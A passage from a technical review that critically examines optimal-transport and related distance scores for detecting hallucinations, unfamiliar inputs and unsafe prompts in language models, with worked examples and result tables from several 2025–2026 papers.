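Onyshchuk and colleagues chose their detector's threshold by trying different values on the test summaries. This always inflates measured accuracy, and the effect is large here because only about 57 of the CNN/DailyMail summaries are unfaithful. By a standard approximation, if someone picked the best threshold afterwards, a score with no information would reach an average balanced accuracy of about 54%. It would reach 57.2% or more roughly one time in eight, so the CNN/DailyMail result is weak evidence of any signal. XSum summaries contain more errors, so chance has less effect. If half of them were unfaithful, a score with no information would average about 53%, so the 57.6% and 61.4% there probably reflect a real signal.

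MiniCheck did not have this advantage, since its figures come from a fixed threshold of 0.5. Choosing thresholds on separate validation data raises those figures slightly, to 71.5% and 74.8%. The comparison therefore favoured the transport scores, but they still trailed MiniCheck by 13 to 17 points with T5-base.

It is also unclear whether high or low concentration counted as suspicious. According to the method section, low concentration signals a hallucination, but in the translation data the hallucinations are more concentrated (0.296 against 0.249), as Guerreiro and colleagues had found. An AUROC of 94.6% is possible only if high values count as suspicious. For the summaries, Onyshchuk and colleagues suggest that unfaithful ones may have more diffuse attention on CNN/DailyMail. If they also chose this direction after seeing the results, a useless score would have an average AUROC of about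 56% on that set.

Finally, they place summaries "at the far end" of a spectrum of difficulty because the two T5-base results average 57.4%, below the 62.9% for strongly detached translations. But the 57.4% is a balanced accuracy and the 62.9% is an AUROC. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 62.9% corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of about 59%, which removes most of the gap.

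### Attention from the model that wrote the summary

Other researchers have used the attention of the model that writes the summary, without optimal transport, and with more encouraging results. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how much each attention head of Llama 2 attended to the source compared with the text the model had already written, then trained a simple classifier on these ratios using examples labelled by GPT-4o. A classifier trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 85.3% on summaries when it was given the boundaries of each supported or unsupported passage, but only 66.1% with windows of eight tokens. Chuang and colleagues point out that such windows can mix supported and unsupported words, which is the same dilution problem as before.

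Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, score summaries of medical dialogues and radiology reports without training a classifier. For each word the model writes, they add up the attention on each source sentence and keep the largest total. They combine these totals across each summary sentence and treat a low result as suspicious. The rule for translations is the opposite, since concentrated attention is the warning sign there.

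The AUROC was 76.7% for a model trained on medical data but 58.6% for a general-purpose one. Yan and colleagues credit the medical training for the difference, although the two models also differ in other ways. Comparing sentence embeddings of the summary and the source did about as well on the first model (76.4%) and better on the second (69.7%). For each model, the researchers chose the way of combining the values that worked best on the same data, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, supplied the labels.

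### What a cleaner test would need

A fair test of transfer would require saving the attention weights while a model writes its summaries, then having people mark the unsupported words. It should also include the original score, because the new one could fail because of the changed ground cost or the order of averaging. Including total variation and routing consistency as comparisons would show whether transport contributes anything. AggreFact already has separate validation sets for its recent models, with 459 CNN/DailyMail and 777 XSum summaries, which researchers could use to set the threshold and direction of the score.

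The test would need more unfaithful summaries and better labels. *FIZZ* reports 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 to 4 points for most detectors on the CNN/DailyMail set. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) rechecked AggreFact labels that GPT-4 had disputed and found that at least 6% of the benchmark's samples were mislabelled. At that rate, about 33 labels in the CNN/DailyMail set would be wrong, and only 57 of its summaries are labelled unfaithful.

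Marking errors by type would also make it possible to test the explanation that Onyshchuk and colleagues propose. If it is right, transport scores should be much better at detecting passages where the model invented content than passages where it garbled content from the source, even within the same set of summaries.

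## Can Wasserstein scores detect hallucinations in large language models?

Most large language models lack the separate cross-attention of the translation models, and many prompts contain no source text. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the answer has no source to be faithful to, and a hallucination is a wrong answer. A Wasserstein detector therefore needs other distributions to compare. Researchers have compared several answers to the same question with each other, an answer with its prompt, and one layer of the network with the next.

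Some detectors still use attention. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each attention head's weights on the earlier tokens are from uniform, but it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance.

### Several answers to the same question

A model that knows an answer should give much the same one every time, while a model that is guessing may keep changing its answer. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a score:

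1. Sample ten answers to the prompt at a temperature of 0.5. (The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a lower one gives less varied answers.)
2. Take the hidden state of every answer token from the network's middle layer, and reduce it to 128 numbers with a random projection. An answer with m tokens becomes a distribution with a mass of 1/m on each of its m vectors.
3. Compute W2 between every pair of answers, using the Euclidean distance between hidden states. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
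4. Average the 45 distances. The result, AvgWD, is high when the answers differ a lot.

Two answers with several tokens each allow many transport plans, whereas a softmax vector and a one-hot label allow only one. The ground cost is also more meaningful than a distance between class numbers, because tokens with similar meanings in similar contexts tend to have similar hidden states.

A small disagreement can still be hard to detect in a long answer. Suppose two 20-token answers differ in one token, the hidden states at that token are a distance of 1 apart, and all the other hidden states match. W1 is then at most 1/20 = 0.05, while W2 can be as high as √(1/20) ≈ 0.22, so W2 dilutes the difference less. In practice, changing one token also changes the hidden states of the tokens after it, which makes the disagreement easier to detect.

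The second score, EigenWD, depends on the pattern of the distances instead of their size. It converts each distance Dᵢⱼ into a similarity between 0 and 1, and then combines the eigenvalues λᵢ of the table of similarities:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2b²), where b is the median of the distances above zero

EigenWD = (Σᵢ λᵢ^0.1)^10 / √(Σᵢ λᵢ²)

If all the answers are identical, only one eigenvalue is above zero. Each further distinct answer adds another positive eigenvalue. Raising the eigenvalues to the power 0.1 makes small ones count almost as much as large ones, so the score depends mainly on how many distinct answers there are. The table shows both scores for invented sets of ten answers, calculated without the small constant that the method adds to the diagonal of S for numerical stability.

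| Ten sampled answers | AvgWD | EigenWD |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Nine identical, the other at a distance of 1 | 0.20 | 285 |
| Two groups of five, at a distance of 1 | 0.56 | 505 |
| All different, each pair at a distance of 1 | 1 | 820 million |
| All different, each pair at a distance of 0.1 | 0.1 | 820 million |

The enormous values don't affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. The last two rows are more concerning. Because b is the median distance, dividing every distance by ten leaves EigenWD unchanged, so ten slightly different wordings of a correct answer can get the same score as ten unrelated answers. AvgWD does not have this problem, but it depends on how far apart a model's hidden states usually are, so each model needs its own threshold.

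#### A small but fairly consistent lead

Ding and colleagues tested five open models on four datasets. CoQA and SQuAD contain questions about a passage, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and CNN/DailyMail contains news articles to summarise. The table gives each model's average AUROC over the four datasets, in per cent. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of the ten answers overlaps. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and takes the entropy of the group sizes. EigenScore represents each answer as a single vector and uses the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance.

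| Model | AvgWD | EigenWD | Best of five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 73.2 | 74.3 | 71.5 (lexical similarity) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 74.3 | 74.4 | 72.3 (lexical similarity) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.2 | 73.5 | 71.8 (semantic entropy) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 70.1 | 69.0 | 69.1 (semantic entropy) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 72.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 (EigenScore) |

AvgWD beat all five baselines in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so its small lead is probably real. It averaged 72.6% over all 20, compared with 70.2% for lexical similarity. Most of the signal therefore comes from sampling ten answers, and comparing their hidden states by optimal transport instead of comparing their words adds about two points. The paper does not test the obvious simpler alternative of averaging each answer's hidden states and measuring the distance between the averages.

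EigenWD's lead over lexical similarity also shrinks with more samples. On Llama 3.1, going from ten answers to twenty raised EigenWD from 73.5% to 74.4% and lexical similarity from 70.5% to 73.1%. Temperature matters more than the number of samples. On the smaller Qwen3 model, AvgWD reached 70.1% at a temperature of 0.5 but only 63.7% at 0.1, where the answers hardly vary, and 67.8% at 0.9, where even good answers vary a lot.

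The labels make these results less certain. For CoQA and SQuAD, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences and, in its usual form, penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.4 and counts as a hallucination. Some of the "hallucinations" may be correct answers with more words than the reference, and a detector could score well by picking up differences in length. GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers and the summaries. The scores did worst on the summaries, at 62.5% to 69.4%.

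Each score also applies to a question as a whole rather than to an individual answer. If nine answers are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney", all ten share the same AvgWD. The score can warn a user that the model is unsure, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

Ding and colleagues call the method lightweight because it needs no training or external knowledge, but it needs ten answers even though a user wants only one. It then solves 45 exact transport problems, or 190 if there are twenty answers. They acknowledge the higher time complexity but give no running times.

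#### Using another model's hidden states

Companies often keep their models' hidden states private. In those cases, Ding and colleagues run the sampled answers through an open "teacher" model and compare the teacher's hidden states instead. They tested this on answers from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model, with three teachers and three datasets of science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions.

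With Llama 2 as the teacher and ten answers from DeepSeek, EigenWD averaged 77.4%, compared with 73.2% for effective rank, another score based on eigenvalues. The paper highlights this case and concludes that the method significantly outperforms all the baselines. But the choice of teacher matters, and across the six pairings of model and teacher, EigenWD had the best average in three and scored below effective rank in the other three. For GPT-4o mini with Qwen3 as the teacher, it averaged 65.5%, below the 67.4% of lexical similarity, which needs no teacher.

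None of these models is recent. Llama 2 came out in 2023, GPT-4o mini in 2024 and Qwen3 in the spring of 2025. The largest open model in the tests has 32 billion parameters.

### A difference between groups is not yet a detector

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, also sample many answers to each question, but they use the Wasserstein distance to compare groups of answers. They asked ten models for facts such as who won Wimbledon in 2022. Each model answered 200 questions 150 times, for a total of 300,000 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as correct, a hallucination or an admission of ignorance. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions.

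A separate sentence encoder turned each answer into a vector. For each question, Ricco and colleagues collected the distances between pairs of correct answers and the distances between pairs of hallucinated ones, then measured W1 between the two collections. It averaged 1.02, compared with 0.34 when they shuffled the labels. The correct answers generally lay closer together, as one would expect if a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones.

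This is good evidence that the two groups differ on average. The paper also reports that the distance exceeded the shuffled baseline for 87.6% of questions. That baseline is the average distance over the shuffles, so random labels would produce a larger distance about half the time. Exceeding it is a much easier test than the usual 5% significance level.

Even a highly reliable difference between groups may be of little use for judging individual cases. Suppose two bell curves have equal width and means half a standard deviation apart. W1 between them is half a standard deviation, however many samples we draw. With shuffled labels, W1 shrinks towards zero as the samples grow, so the difference becomes highly significant. But the AUROC for telling members of the two groups apart stays at 64%.

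Ricco and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their data. The average distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the average distance between answers in the same group. The Wasserstein comparison also requires answers already labeled as correct or hallucinated, so it cannot be used to label them.

#### From groups to labels

To classify individual answers, Ricco and colleagues first apply Fisher discriminant analysis to labelled answers, which finds the direction in the embedding space that best separates the two groups. Along this direction, the ratio rises from 1.13 to 7.26. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because a direction that separates the labelled answers is easy to find with at most 150 answers in 384 dimensions.

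The test on held-out answers is more informative. The method computes a new answer's distances along this direction to the labelled correct answers and to the labelled hallucinations. It then uses W1 to check which set is more similar to the distances among that group's own answers. Trained on two thirds of the answers to each question, the method averaged 87.2% accuracy on the rest. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught, was 90.7%.

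Most of the answers were wrong, so the table compares the method's accuracy (in per cent) with a baseline, the accuracy of calling every answer a hallucination.

| Model | Calling everything a hallucination | The method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| Yi 1.5, 9 billion | 86.9 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 66.4 | 85.2 |
| Average of ten models | 80.9 | 87.2 |

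The method is clearly useful on Phi-4, but on Mistral it is slightly worse than a detector that ignores the answers. At an average hallucination rate of 80.9%, calling every answer a hallucination would also give an F1 score of about 89%. Label quality limits how much the accuracy figures mean, since human annotators agreed with Claude's labels on only 87.9% of a sample of 1,000.

The method also needs labelled answers to the same question, and its performance levels off after 30 to 50 of them. Labelling them requires already knowing the correct answer, such as who won Wimbledon in 2022, so the method would not help a user who has asked a new question. It could save work when labelling a large set of repeated answers for research.

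### The answer and its prompt

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and includes them in the prompt, so the answer again has a source, even without cross-attention. In this setting, a hallucination is content that the supplied documents do not support. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) treats the hidden states of the prompt's tokens as one distribution and those of the answer's tokens as another, and uses the distance between them as a hallucination score.

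Their main choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires no transport plan. In its simplest version, for prompt tokens x and answer tokens y,

MMD² = 2 E[d(x, y)] − E[d(x, x′)] − E[d(y, y′)]

where E is an average over pairs of tokens. The result is high when tokens from the prompt and the answer are further apart than tokens within each.

They also tested an optimal transport score, the Sinkhorn divergence. It takes the smoothed transport cost between the two distributions and subtracts half the smoothed cost of moving each distribution onto itself, so that identical distributions score zero. The table gives AUROC in per cent. RAGTruth consists of longer answers and summaries that people checked by hand, and "average distance" is E[d(x, y)] with the Euclidean distance.

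| Model and data | Sinkhorn divergence | MMD | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth questions | 75.2 | 74.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth summaries | 67.8 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, CoQA | 87.8 | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 98.4 | 97.9 | 93.9 |
| Mistral 7B, RAGTruth questions | 84.7 | 77.2 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B, RAGTruth summaries | 61.2 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B, CoQA | 91.7 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
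| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | 95.3 | 96.6 | 92.4 |

Transport and MMD each win four of the eight comparisons, which is not very surprising because they are closely related. As the smoothing increases, the transport plan spreads each token's mass more evenly, and the Sinkhorn divergence approaches half of the MMD² above if both use the same d. On Mistral, even the plain average distance is within about a point of both on average.

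These AUROCs are much higher than those of Ding and colleagues on datasets with the same names, but the two sets of results are not comparable. The answers and labels differ, and Oblovatny and colleagues use labelled examples to choose up to six attention heads whose outputs best separate the two groups. When they used whole layers instead of selected heads, the AUROC of MMD on CoQA fell from 88.6% to 61.4% for Llama 2.

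#### Should a hallucination be near or far?

It is harder to tell whether a large or a small distance signals a hallucination. Oblovatny and colleagues expected unsupported answers to lie further from the prompt. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they found the opposite and suggested that a hallucinating model takes a "lazy" path and superficially rephrases its context. In a later version, they report that hallucinated answers lie further from the prompt, and they treat a large distance as the warning sign.

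Both could be true of different attention heads. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and the later version picks those where the distance scores of hallucinated answers are highest relative to those of supported ones. The average over the selected heads will tend to be higher for hallucinated answers, even if many other heads show the reverse. Selecting heads this way can still produce a working detector, if it also works on new data, but it gives little evidence about whether hallucinations in general stay close to the prompt or drift away from it.

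Either direction is plausible. An answer that invents a name adds something foreign to the documents, while an evasive answer may mostly repeat the question. A detector that flags only one of these will miss the other.

In the later version, Oblovatny and colleagues also choose the heads using examples from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. This approach still needs labelled data, but not labelled hallucinations. The models in the study all date from 2023, and all have 7 billion parameters except one version of Llama 2, which has 13 billion.

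### One layer and the next

A third option is to examine the network's internal states while it writes a single answer. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) builds on an earlier detector, HalluShift, which is based on the assumption that information moves through the layers differently when a model hallucinates. For each token, the method takes the hidden state at every second layer, converts it to a probability distribution with the softmax function, and measures the Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity between each distribution and the next. It averages these values over the answer's tokens, adds similar measurements of attention and some statistics on token probabilities, and trains a small neural network to classify the answer. The Wasserstein distance is therefore one of several inputs to a trained detector and isn't used as a score by itself.

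It is also an odd use of the distance. A hidden state might have 4,096 coordinates, and like the classes of an image classifier, they have no natural order, so a ground cost based on their numbering would be arbitrary. W1 may instead treat the 4,096 probabilities as an unordered sample of numbers, as OTOD's formula seems to do for images. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this version cannot exceed 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. In both versions, the range of possible values depends on the network's width.

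This fits Alansari and colleagues' conclusion that the Wasserstein distance mostly reflects the model's architecture, and that cosine similarity separates hallucinated from correct answers better. Cosine similarity compares each coordinate with the same coordinate in the next selected layer, so the order of the coordinates does not matter. The paper's main comparison finds hidden-state features more informative than those from attention or token probabilities. But the hidden-state group contains both the Wasserstein distances and the cosine similarities, so the comparison does not isolate the Wasserstein distance's contribution.

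The study tested whether a detector trained in one language works in another. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from an Arabic translation of it. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives AUROC in per cent on about 190 test questions.

| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, 7 billion parameters | 69.9 | 64.7 | 50.7 |
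| SILMA, 9 billion | 70.0 | 78.9 | 43.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 71.5 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.8 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 82.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 |

The signal transfers well from English to Arabic in Phi-4-mini, where training the detector on English even worked slightly better on Arabic answers than training it on Arabic. The signal disappears in ALLaM, and the English-trained detector does worse than guessing in SILMA. Both models specialise in Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that more balanced multilingual training gives the two languages more similar hidden states.

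Transfer to another language also required rescaling the features separately for each language, because the values for Arabic answers differed systematically. A detector would therefore need a collection of Arabic answers before it could classify any, though these would not need labels. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none has more than 14 billion parameters.

### Transport as a tool for other detectors

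Optimal transport can help train a detector without providing its score. The Truthfulness Separator Vector, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, starts with a few labelled answers and uses transport to assign provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, to many unlabelled ones. These answers then serve as extra training data. Transport suits this task because its constraints can fix the share of answers that receives each label, which keeps the method from labelling nearly everything as truthful. The detector judges a new answer by its hidden state.

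*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (September 2025) combines several uncertainty measures into one vector per answer and ranks the vectors with a transport map. The measures alone do not determine an order, because one might be higher for answer A and another for answer B. How well the ranking detects hallucinations depends on which measures are used. Good results from either method would support using transport to assign labels or combine scores, but not the idea that hallucinations lie at a large Wasserstein distance from anything.

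### Errors that the model repeats

Scores based on sampled answers detect disagreement between the answers, so they miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, AvgWD is 0, the same as for ten answers of "Canberra". More samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it says "Sydney" 95% of the time, all ten samples will still be "Sydney" about 60% of the time.

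A simple calculation shows how much consistent errors can lower the AUROC. Suppose a model always repeats its correct answers word for word and also repeats a share c of its wrong ones. A perfect measure of disagreement catches the other wrong answers but cannot distinguish the repeated ones from correct answers, so its AUROC is 1 − c/2. If the model repeats half of its errors, no improvement in the distance can raise the AUROC above 75%. Ding and colleagues report results close to this level, but they do not report how many of the errors were consistent, so other causes may be just as important.

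Ricco and colleagues excluded such errors because they wanted to study cases in which the model demonstrably has the right information. They dropped any question with fewer than five correct or fewer than five hallucinated answers out of 150. This removed 22% of the questions on average, including all those that a model almost always got wrong. Their finding that hallucinations are more spread out therefore does not apply to errors that a model makes consistently, which might be clustered as tightly as correct answers.

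The opposite mistake happens when a question has many good answers. If asked to name a river in Europe, a model might answer "Danube", "Rhine" and "Loire" in separate responses, and AvgWD would rise even though every answer is right.

The other two comparisons could in principle detect a repeated error, since they score one answer at a time. An answer that contradicts a retrieved document still contradicts it when the model repeats the answer. The layer features of Alansari and colleagues might also help, and TruthfulQA is a suitable test because its questions are built around misconceptions. But their results do not separate repeated errors from errors that vary.

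A direct test would sample many answers to each question, keep only the questions the model always gives the same answer to, and compare detectors on those. If the repeated answers were word-for-word identical, AvgWD would be 0 for every question and its AUROC would be exactly 50%.

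## Can Wasserstein scores recognise text unlike the training data?

Hallucination detectors check a model's output, but a language model can also receive unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a model that summarises news.

The image methods do not carry over directly to text. *WOOD* and prototype-based optimal transport need a short list of classes, and a generative language model has none. The nearest equivalent is its vocabulary, but that can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the next token is weak evidence of what kind of text the input is. Texts also differ in length, so the number of feature vectors varies between inputs.

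Deciding what counts as the training data is a harder problem. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, 2026) point out that many companies keep their training data secret, and that even open collections are too large to compute feature averages over. Hofmann and colleagues add that large models go through several phases of training, so it is unclear which phase defines "normal". Text detectors therefore measure unfamiliarity relative to a chosen reference collection, such as a summariser's own training articles or the prompts a company expects from its users. A recipe is unfamiliar input for a news summariser, for example, but hardly for a general chatbot.

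### Moving words instead of pixels

Optimal transport can easily compare texts of different lengths, because each text can be represented as a distribution with a total mass of 1. Kusner and colleagues used this approach in 2015 for Word Mover's Distance. *Bridging the Gap* (2016) explains that each word's mass is its share of the words in the text, and that the ground cost of moving mass from one word to another is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings. The distance between two texts is the lowest total cost of moving all the mass from the words of one to the words of the other.

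Suppose the reference text is "doctor arrives", and the distances between its words and those of two other texts are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | physician | comes | prices | fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| arrives | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Each word has a mass of 0.5. The distance to "physician comes" is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and the distance to "prices fell" is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.9. Neither text shares a word with the reference, so the total variation distance is 1 for both. A detector could compute an anomaly score by averaging the Wasserstein distance over the few closest reference texts, as Wass-to-Data does with attention.

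The advantage over counting words may be smaller than this example suggests. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) found that in high-dimensional embedding spaces, Word Mover's Distance resembles the distance between normalised word counts, both in its values and in its performance. This may be because most pairs of different words are about equally far apart in these spaces. If every pair were exactly a distance c apart, Word Mover's Distance would be c times the total variation distance between the normalised word counts.

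It also ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical. Hidden states reduce this problem because they depend on each token's context. Ding and colleagues already use them to compare sampled answers.

### Few direct tests, mostly on whole collections

There appear to be few tests of transport scores on single texts. Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport did poorly on its five text datasets, which represented each text as one vector instead of a cloud of tokens.

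The closest test of token clouds compares whole collections. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, developed a distance for checking whether a model's output resembles real text:

1. Run each text through a fixed language model and collect the hidden state of every token.
2. Project these onto a random direction, which turns each token into one number, and sort the numbers.
3. Add up the sorted numbers with random weights, so that each text becomes a single number.
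4. Do the same for the other collection, and compute W2 between the two lists by sorting them.
5. Repeat with many random directions and weights, and average the squared distances.

This "double slicing" uses sorting in place of transport between collections of distributions, which is very slow to compute. It also helps with high-dimensional text features because the bound on its sampling error shrinks at the same rate in any dimension, unlike that of the ordinary Wasserstein distance. The rate is n to the power −1/4 for n texts, so halving the bound still takes 16 times as many texts.

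In one experiment, which resembles drift in a news feed, the reference was a mixture of world news and sports articles. Removing the sports articles increased the distance, and so did adding articles on two other topics. In another experiment, Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 web texts with copies of a single text. The distance rose sharply, while perplexity under a reference model (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) improved from 14.1 to 8.9. A detector that scores texts one by one can miss such a change, because each copy is an ordinary text.

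Kornhardt and colleagues recommend 5,000 texts per collection. At that size, two sets of real web text were 2.1 apart, while the closest generated collection in their main comparison was 19.0 from real text. These results suggest the distance could detect large shifts, but the study does not measure false alarms or detection rates. It also does not solve the point-mass problem, which returns if one collection contains a single text.

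*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) uses the maximum mean discrepancy and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The latter is the largest gap between two running totals, whereas W1 on a line is the area between them. *Streaming Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) introduced a way to estimate a sliced Wasserstein distance as data arrive, and tested it on detecting changes in a stream. A similar test on documents would show whether the area detects drift better than the largest gap.

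### What averaging the tokens hides

Many text detectors first average a text's token features into one vector, which can lose the information that separates normal from unfamiliar text. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them. A Wasserstein distance between a normal text's tokens and an unfamiliar text's tokens could, because each token would have to move a distance of about 2.

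Their method, AP-OOD, keeps the average but changes the weights. For a text with token features zₛ and a learned direction w, it computes

a(Z) = Σₛ αₛ (w · zₛ), where αₛ is proportional to exp(β w · zₛ)

and the weights αₛ add up to 1. It then compares a(Z) with the same quantity for all the training tokens together, and adds up the squared differences over many directions. With β = 0, every token has equal weight, and the score becomes the Mahalanobis distance of the average if there are as many directions as feature dimensions. A higher β gives more weight to tokens that lie far along w. In the toy example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the normal tokens have projections of 2 and −2, and their weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both have projections of 0, so their average is 0 and the two kinds of text separate.

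This pooling is closely related to distances between distributions. Hofmann and colleagues show that a(Z) is a ratio of two averages in kernel feature spaces, the kind of average that the maximum mean discrepancy compares. The pooling also resembles Kornhardt and colleagues' method, because both project the tokens onto a direction and add them up with unequal weights. AP-OOD learns its directions and weights tokens by the size of their projections, whereas the sliced distance uses random directions and weights tokens by their rank.

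The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, both in per cent, for detectors that use the features of the input. The summariser was trained on XSum and the translation model on English–French data. Deep SVDD learns a mapping that places normal data inside a small sphere.

| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail articles | Average of four summarisation sets | Average of eight translation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 69.0 / 92.2 | 88.4 / 39.7 | 71.0 / 80.5 |
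| Nearest neighbours | 54.3 / 99.4 | 80.4 / 60.6 | 71.0 / 80.3 |
| Deep SVDD | 75.8 / 74.2 | 91.6 / 27.8 | 69.7 / 83.1 |
| AP-OOD | 97.5 / 12.9 | 98.9 / 4.7 | 74.8 / 75.3 |

The gain on CNN/Daily Mail is large, and it comes from distinguishing one kind of news from another, which is harder than distinguishing news from casual dialogue. On translation, AP-OOD still accepts three quarters of the unfamiliar texts. It can be trained without outliers, but Hofmann and colleagues chose its settings using outliers from C4, a large collection of web text. Also training on outliers raised the translation average to 88.3%.

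On Pythia-160M, a small general model whose training data are public, AP-OOD averaged 86.7%, compared with 77.6% for perplexity. None of these comparisons includes a Wasserstein distance between token clouds, so it is unknown whether learned pooling does better than optimal transport.

### Treating unsafe prompts as unusual ones

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as the reference and flags prompts that deviate from them. Its method, T3, turns each prompt into a vector with a sentence encoder and draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest safe neighbours. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k nearest test prompts, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside it, and how many. Repeating these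 four measurements with three encoders gives twelve numbers, which a model fitted to the safe prompts converts into an anomaly score.

The second ball makes the score depend on the other prompts in the test batch, much as prototype-based optimal transport does for images. A prompt that arrives alone has no test neighbours, so a deployed system has to supply some.

The next table gives AUROC, then the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful texts (the reverse of the FPR95 above). For each dataset, it shows the competing detector with the fewest false alarms. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer, and PolyGuard is a model trained to recognise harmful content.

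| Harmful texts | T3, one-class SVM version | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4 / 2.0 | 92.1 / 51.7 (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 99.1 / 3.5 | 97.9 / 10.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 96.8 / 17.2 | 97.1 / 14.1 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 95.8 / 17.3 | 86.7 / 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| BeaverTails | 60.8 / 87.6 | 80.7 / 72.7 (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 58.0 / 87.6 | 79.3 / 73.8 (Perspective API) |

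Ganguly and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson for the best baseline, but those rates are for a different baseline, DuoGuard. Compared with Perspective API, their method reduces false alarms on Davidson about threefold, not eighteenfold.

A larger concern is that T3 may detect the style of a text rather than whether it is harmful. The safe examples are instructions written for AI assistants, while the first three datasets contain social media posts and comments. A detector that flagged every post or comment, harmful or not, would do very well on those datasets. Style cannot explain all the results, since AdvBench also consists of instructions. But T3 is weak on BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful requests read much like ordinary questions.

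The results in other languages have the same weakness. T3 learned from English prompts and reached an AUROC of about 98% on toxic text in each of 14 languages. The safe test prompts came from the same English collection, so a detector that flagged all German text would also seem to detect German toxicity. A test would need harmless German prompts to show whether T3 detects toxicity or only the change of language.

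### When unfamiliar text scores as more normal

Several image methods that Ganguly and colleagues adapted to text did worse than guessing. One of them, AdaScale, had an AUROC of 10.6% on the Davidson tweets, so it separated the two groups well but ranked them in the wrong order.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) investigates such reversals with the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Nine features describe how an input's hidden states change from layer to layer, and the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from normal examples of the same kind of text.

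Differences in text length can make a detector look better than it is. Saghir adapted a score for detecting hallucinations to inputs, and it reached 91.9% on spam messages. When he compared only spam and normal messages of similar length, it fell to 53.0%. His own distance score did not drop on spam after length matching (82.8% before and 84.8% after), but it rated toxic and hateful text as less anomalous than normal text.

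| Length-matched test inputs | Distance score, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Spam | 74.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 65.7 |
| Toxic conversations | 45.7 |
| Hateful tweets | 44.4 |

The features did contain useful information. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 65.6% on the toxic conversations and 64.4% on the hateful tweets. The distance failed because these groups were more tightly clustered than the normal texts. For any group,

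average squared distance from the reference = (squared distance of the group's centre) + (the group's spread)

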